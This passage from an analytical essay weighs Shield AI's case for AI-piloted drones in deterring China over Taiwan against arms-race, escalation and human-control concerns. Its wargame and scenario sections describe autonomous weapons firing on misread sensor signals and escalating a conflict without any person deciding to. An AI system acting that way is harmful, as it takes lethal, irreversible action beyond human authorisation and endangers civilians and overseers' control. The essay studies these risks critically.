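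China then moved from a quarantine to a blockade and missile strikes. In the shallow Taiwan Strait, its forces destroyed the drones faster than replacements could arrive. The drones did much better in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, where they swarmed and sank Chinese ships. The leader of the China team concluded that the drones could shape Chinese operations but not deter them, because Beijing's decision would be political and the military balance would be only one consideration. This was a single game about submarines, with Americans playing the Chinese, so it can't settle whether autonomous aircraft would deter China. Still, the result went against Tseng's claim, and the game is the closest thing to a direct test of it.

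### Arming Taiwan

Shield AI's answer to some of this is to equip Taiwan itself with the drones. It has signed a teaming agreement with AIDC, a Taiwanese aerospace company, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Developing Taiwan's Drone Ecosystem*. Taiwan's government has committed roughly $3 billion to building up a domestic drone industry.

Tseng argued in August 2026 that much of what Taiwan buys, or is told to buy, will become "expensive, useless hardware" once China cuts off GPS and communications. He meant precision weapons that steer by GPS and any system that needs a live link to a human operator. He wants Taiwan and the United States to test every weapon under jamming before they buy it, or to require that it has already succeeded under jamming in Ukraine.

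The advice is good, although it also suits a company that sells jam-resistant software. Pettyjohn and Campbell, who don't sell AI pilots, also expect Taiwan to lose GPS and satellite communications, but their solutions are mostly simple. An underwater drone could wait for a ship with the right magnetic or acoustic signature. A small attack drone could lock on to a target chosen by its operator and keep going if the link failed. Ukrainian companies already make cheap versions of that. Taiwan needs some autonomy in a very large number of weapons but may need the most advanced AI pilots in only a few.

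Taiwan is far from having enough drones. It can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, about as many as Ukraine makes in a day and a half. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028. Production has started slowly partly because Taiwan wants to avoid Chinese parts, which makes its drones expensive.

### Could America keep its lead?

China displayed its own answer to AI-piloted jets at a military parade in September 2025. It showed at least five new drone designs, according to The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*, and Janes reported that Chinese announcers called two of them "unmanned air dominance planes". A parade shows that a country can build an airframe, or at least a model of one, but not how well the aircraft flies itself. American planners therefore have the same trouble judging Chinese software as Chinese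 planners have judging American software.

Procurement documents are better evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related work that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the military is trying many things quickly. However, the requests don't show whether the military got what it wanted. The study also leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work, so it may miss much of the most relevant material.

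The same researchers see real weaknesses. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's military has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train AI, such as the signatures of foreign radars. China also still depends on foreign chips for the most demanding AI. According to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, it is impossible to know which country is ahead. Tseng's belief that America leads is reasonable, but neither he nor Beijing can be sure of it, and an American lead won't deter Beijing if Beijing doesn't recognise it.

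China's advantage in manufacturing is much less in doubt. Tseng acknowledged in August that the United States cannot match China's production alone, even if it mobilises. By his figures, China has two to three times America's industrial capacity and installed nearly ten times as many industrial robots in 2024. This is a problem for his prediction that millions of cheap drones will be the next great deterrent, because China is the country best able to build them. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, expects China's large and varied fleet to absorb heavy losses in a war.

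Tseng replies that America could add its capacity to that of partners such as Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Taiwan itself, and he thinks the total is probably greater than China's. He may be right about the total, but China's government can direct its factories by itself, while the allies would have to agree on designs, share technology and each decide to take part. India might well stay out of a war over Taiwan, and Taiwan's factories would be under bombardment or blockade. The allies' capacity would deter China most if they used it to build stockpiles before a crisis.

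*The Arsenal of Democracy*, a December 2025 article on deterring China, similarly locates the weakness in American industry, which can't produce enough. It judges from public wargames that America would probably win a large war with China today, at significant cost, but that this shortfall is shrinking the margin. It argues that Washington should show China that no single capability can transform the military balance, which is close to the opposite of promising that AI pilots will do so.

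Software spreads more easily than factories do. Tseng says two engineers can now fit an AI pilot to an attack drone in under two weeks. That is less than one engineer-month of work, down from 2,700 four years earlier. Shield AI credits much of the gain to tools it built itself, which a rival would have to steal or recreate. The rest came from existing tools, and Chinese engineers have good tools too. Once a rival has a comparable toolkit, it can also move its software to new aircraft in days.

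Ukraine has already lost a lead in drones this way. CNAS found that Ukraine kept inventing new ways to use drones, but that Russia quickly adapted and then expanded production beyond what Ukraine could match. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) calls for America to seek a technological edge over China, yet accepts that many innovations no longer give a lasting advantage and that the side that adapts fastest wins. For deterrence to work as Shield AI argues, America would have to keep renewing its lead and keep convincing China that it had done so.

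Deterrence by denial may not require an American lead in autonomy. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross 170 kilometres of water in ships that are hard to hide, while Taiwan could scatter small launchers among cities and forests. Even if both sides had equally good AI pilots, Taiwan's drones would have the easier targets. China would use its own drones to hunt the launchers, so Taiwan would still need air defences, decoys and many spare drones, but it could have all of these without America being ahead in AI.

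## Does the pursuit of that lead make war more likely?

If Taiwan can be defended without an American lead in AI pilots, the risks of pursuing that lead matter more. Critics in arms control and AI safety fear that rivals will arm in response, governments will start wars more readily, crises will escalate too fast to stop, and people will lose control of the weapons.

### Will rivals arm in response?

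In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers*. Thousands of researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Autonomous weapons, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. The signatories warned that if any major power pushed ahead with these weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army because they need no rare materials. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 Google DeepMind and other companies and researchers signed a pledge from the same institute not to help make or use lethal autonomous weapons.

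The warning rests on the theory of the security dilemma, in which arms that one state buys for its safety make a rival feel less safe, so the rival arms too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when rivals can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. By that test, some drones are much more provocative than others. Short-range drones on Taiwan could sink ships in the strait but could hardly threaten Shanghai. A long-range jet such as the X-BAT could defend Taiwan or bomb Chinese airfields, so Chinese generals would have to plan for both.

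Brandon Tseng answers that rivals will build better weapons anyway. He told Masters of Scale that defence can be "very cat-and-mouse", with each side's better missile prompting a better one from the other, much as phone makers compete. This fairly describes an arms race, though he worries about it less than his critics do. He also told senators that Chinese media compare their country's AI pilots with Shield AI's, which suggests that American progress spurs China on.

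Cheap attack drones have spread since 2015, as the signatories predicted. But the biggest push came from the war in Ukraine, where two armies needed them urgently, and American restraint would probably not have prevented that. Restraint might have made more difference to expensive jets, which few countries can build.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. That figure is a useful check on talk of an arms race, but it probably excludes most of the cost of the aircraft that AI flies. Scharre sees an "adoption competition" that the military best at learning to use the technology will win. He does fear an arms race in speed, in which one side's faster machines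 force the other to hand over decisions it would rather leave to people.

### Will governments start wars more readily?

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. They expect well-matched powers to have more small clashes that could grow into large ones, and strong countries to face less opposition at home when they attack weak ones. The argument doesn't depend on the weapons malfunctioning, so Shield AI can't answer it by making Hivemind more reliable, and better AI pilots would, if anything, be more tempting to use.

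The effect could cancel out deterrence by denial. In the earlier example, the attacker does not go to war because the defender's drones raise the cost of war to 70, leaving him with an expected loss of 20. Suppose 40 of that 70 is the political damage from his own soldiers' deaths, and he halves it by sending his own drones. The war then costs him 50, his expected loss falls to zero, and the defender's drones no longer deter him.

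This matters least for an invasion of Taiwan, because China would still need soldiers to land and hold the island. It matters more for air strikes. In 2011 American aircraft bombed Libya for months without Congress's approval. The Obama administration argued that the law limiting such operations did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. AI pilots would let a future president make the same argument about attacking a country with much better air defences.

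*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that machine wars will be easier to start and harder to finish. According to the essay, human suffering breaks a country's will to fight more than anything else does, so armies that begin by destroying each other's machines will end up killing people anyway. The war in Ukraine, which has combined huge numbers of drones with huge casualties, fits this well. But the essay's evidence is mostly historical analogy, beginning with the Peloponnesian War, and wars fought by millions of soldiers have also been hard to end.

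Shield AI's best reply is that its aircraft save lives. In *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*, the company's general counsel, Carlson (2023), recalls two fellow pilots from his last deployment to Afghanistan, one who left early for a trauma centre and one who died. He writes that software could have flown their missions. Few people would want pilots to die to make politicians more cautious about going to war.

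Uncrewed aircraft can also calm a crisis, because a government that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. Donald Trump suggested as much after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. AI pilots may therefore make it easier both to start a fight and to avoid retaliating after an incident, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Could machines turn a crisis into a war?

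*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer, describes how autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. If two hostile swarms are close together during a crisis, each could badly damage the other within seconds, so a side that waits for a person to check an apparent attack may lose its swarm. But if one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fires, the other swarm fires back. Neither side can test for this properly beforehand, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

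This is a form of crisis instability, in which conditions reward striking first or let a crisis escalate before leaders can stop it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, added in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a state may strike first simply because it fears losing quickly to a faster enemy. But he pointed out that militaries want weapons they can control, which gives them a selfish reason for caution.

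Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms sped up a fall of about 9% in American share prices. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre told Rodriguez that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame set in a future conflict where autonomous systems were common. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. They could choose how much their systems did without human approval, and some increased that autonomy to show resolve. When North Korea launched a missile that the players had not expected, allied systems in an automatic mode responded with force, which escalated the conflict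 without anyone having decided to do so. The researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which counts against Shield AI's case. This was one game with imagined technology, so it makes accidental escalation plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

Tseng replies to such fears that AI pilots are carefully engineered. He told Masters of Scale that the Air Force demanded proof of reliability before it let Hivemind fly an F-16, and that the software cannot simply decide to do something people have not allowed. That is a good answer to fears of a machine with a will of its own, but the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe do exactly what their makers allowed. The trouble comes when those swarms interact with an enemy's software for the first time.

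Shield AI could make a better argument from the design of the X-BAT. Fighters parked on a few known runways are tempting targets for a surprise attack, and their owner may want to launch them before they are lost. Jets like the X-BAT, which can hide and move, reduce both temptations. Because nobody is on board, they can also hold their fire until they are shot at. But China's fighters need runways, and a large force of hidden American jets within range would make those fighters less safe.

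### Who decides to kill?

Tseng says that the use of lethal force is "100% a human decision". But his company's aircraft are built to work without a link to any human, and he expects one person to command thousands of them. If each drone needs one decision an hour, a commander of 1,000 drones has 3.6 seconds for each decision, and a commander of 10,000 has about a third of a second.

The commander would have more time if most drones found nothing. If one in fifty found a target each hour, 1,000 drones would require 20 decisions an hour, or one every three minutes. That might be enough time, but in a battle many targets are likely to appear at once.

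Tseng himself estimates that for every Hellfire missile American forces fired from a Predator, they called off 25 other strikes because of the risk to civilians. Teams of analysts studied each target first and often could not tell who was inside a building. One person with a thousand drones could not do that work for each drone's target.

Carlson proposes that people keep control of weapons, despite jamming and large numbers, by setting limits in advance. For example, a commander could tell a weapon to strike a certain place only if it confirms that an enemy military vehicle is there, and otherwise to abort. The commander would still have to obey the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the risk to civilians proportionate to the military need. Carlson argues that such weapons give people more control than today's guided bombs, which can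 follow a laser or a GPS coordinate but little else.

This argument is convincing for a warship far out at sea. It is less so for a lorry in a town, because the risk to civilians depends on who is nearby when the weapon strikes, and the commander may have set the limits an hour earlier. Carlson also compares the software's mistakes with those of a Hellfire missile, which sometimes misses, but at a rate that testing can predict. But one missile's miss usually has little to do with the next one's, whereas a thousand drones running the same software could all mistake the same kind of civilian vehicle for a missile launcher.

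Carlson wrote in 2023 that Shield AI was focused on resisting jamming, mainly for reconnaissance, and not on automating lethality. The company has since put Hivemind in munitions and unveiled a fighter, so it now matters much more who chooses the targets. Tseng's "100%" is true only if setting the limits counts as making the decision. Many of his listeners probably assume that a person approves each target.

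He also told Masters of Scale that this was the Pentagon's policy. Scharre, who helped write the policy, says that keeping a human in the loop is a strong belief among senior officers but "not actually official US policy". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also calls the requirement a myth. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and substantially revised it in January 2023. It mainly requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force.

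The 2023 text also requires a weapon to stay within the time and area that its operators intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request new instructions. A jammed drone can't send a request, so it would have to break off. Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review for urgent military needs, according to Breaking Defense, and as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the review.

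The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of acting autonomously are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. In a desperate war, a government could change that policy much faster than it could build a new weapon.

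Critics want Congress to make the rules harder to change. On 3 June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote to the armed services committees. They objected that the directive never defines "appropriate levels" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. They asked for a law requiring a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. A commander with 3.6 seconds clearly would not meet that standard. Carlson's advance limits probably would not meet it either, unless the operator had already selected the particular target.

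Two days later, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken commanders' judgment over the use of force. By July a Senate committee had approved its own rules, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their path through Congress uncertain.

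### When can rivals hold back?

The usual objection to such limits is that China would ignore them. Whether that makes American restraint foolish depends on what each side wants most. The tables below use illustrative numbers. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to America, and the second is its value to China.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China arms |
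|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America does better by arming whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China arms. China faces the same choice, so both arm and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this unless something punishes the side that breaks it.

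The second table is an assurance game, in which each side likes mutual restraint best:

| | China holds back | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **America arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

America should now hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. If r is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r to America, and arming is worth 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r, so restraint is better when r is more than a half. Inspections could raise r, and a reputation for cheating would lower it.

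The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If that outcome is worth 0 to America instead of 1, r must be more than two-thirds. If AI pilots will be decisive, as Shield AI claims, restraint is harder to justify, because a state caught without them has more to lose.

Tseng has given two different impressions of which game America is in. In his 2023 Senate statement, he suggested that America's enemies would not restrain their AI, which would make holding back alone a mistake in either table. In 2026 he told Masters of Scale that even adversaries claim to want humans to keep making the decision to use lethal force. He did not say he believed them. If they mean it, the second table may be closer to the truth, and it would be worth looking for ways to check.

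Checking compliance is difficult because the difference between a permitted weapon and a banned one may be in the software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon with a software update after they leave. Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong.

Most governments want to try for a treaty anyway. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The chair of a committee under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had just proposed 15 days of negotiations a year for the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. The proposal needed consensus among the convention's 128 parties, which met in Geneva in November.

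The talks broke down before dawn on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, says the conference settled for a much weaker mandate to work out an agreement that may not be legally binding. Before the conference, the same outlet reported that the United States, like Russia, was trying to block binding rules.

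Russia and the United States could still agree to rules about behaviour that each can observe. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed on how their warships should act when they met at sea, and each navy could see whether the other complied. A similar agreement could require swarms to keep a minimum distance from foreign ships and aircraft. That would give people more time to find out whether a flash on a sensor was a missile, though it would not stop anyone from building AI pilots.
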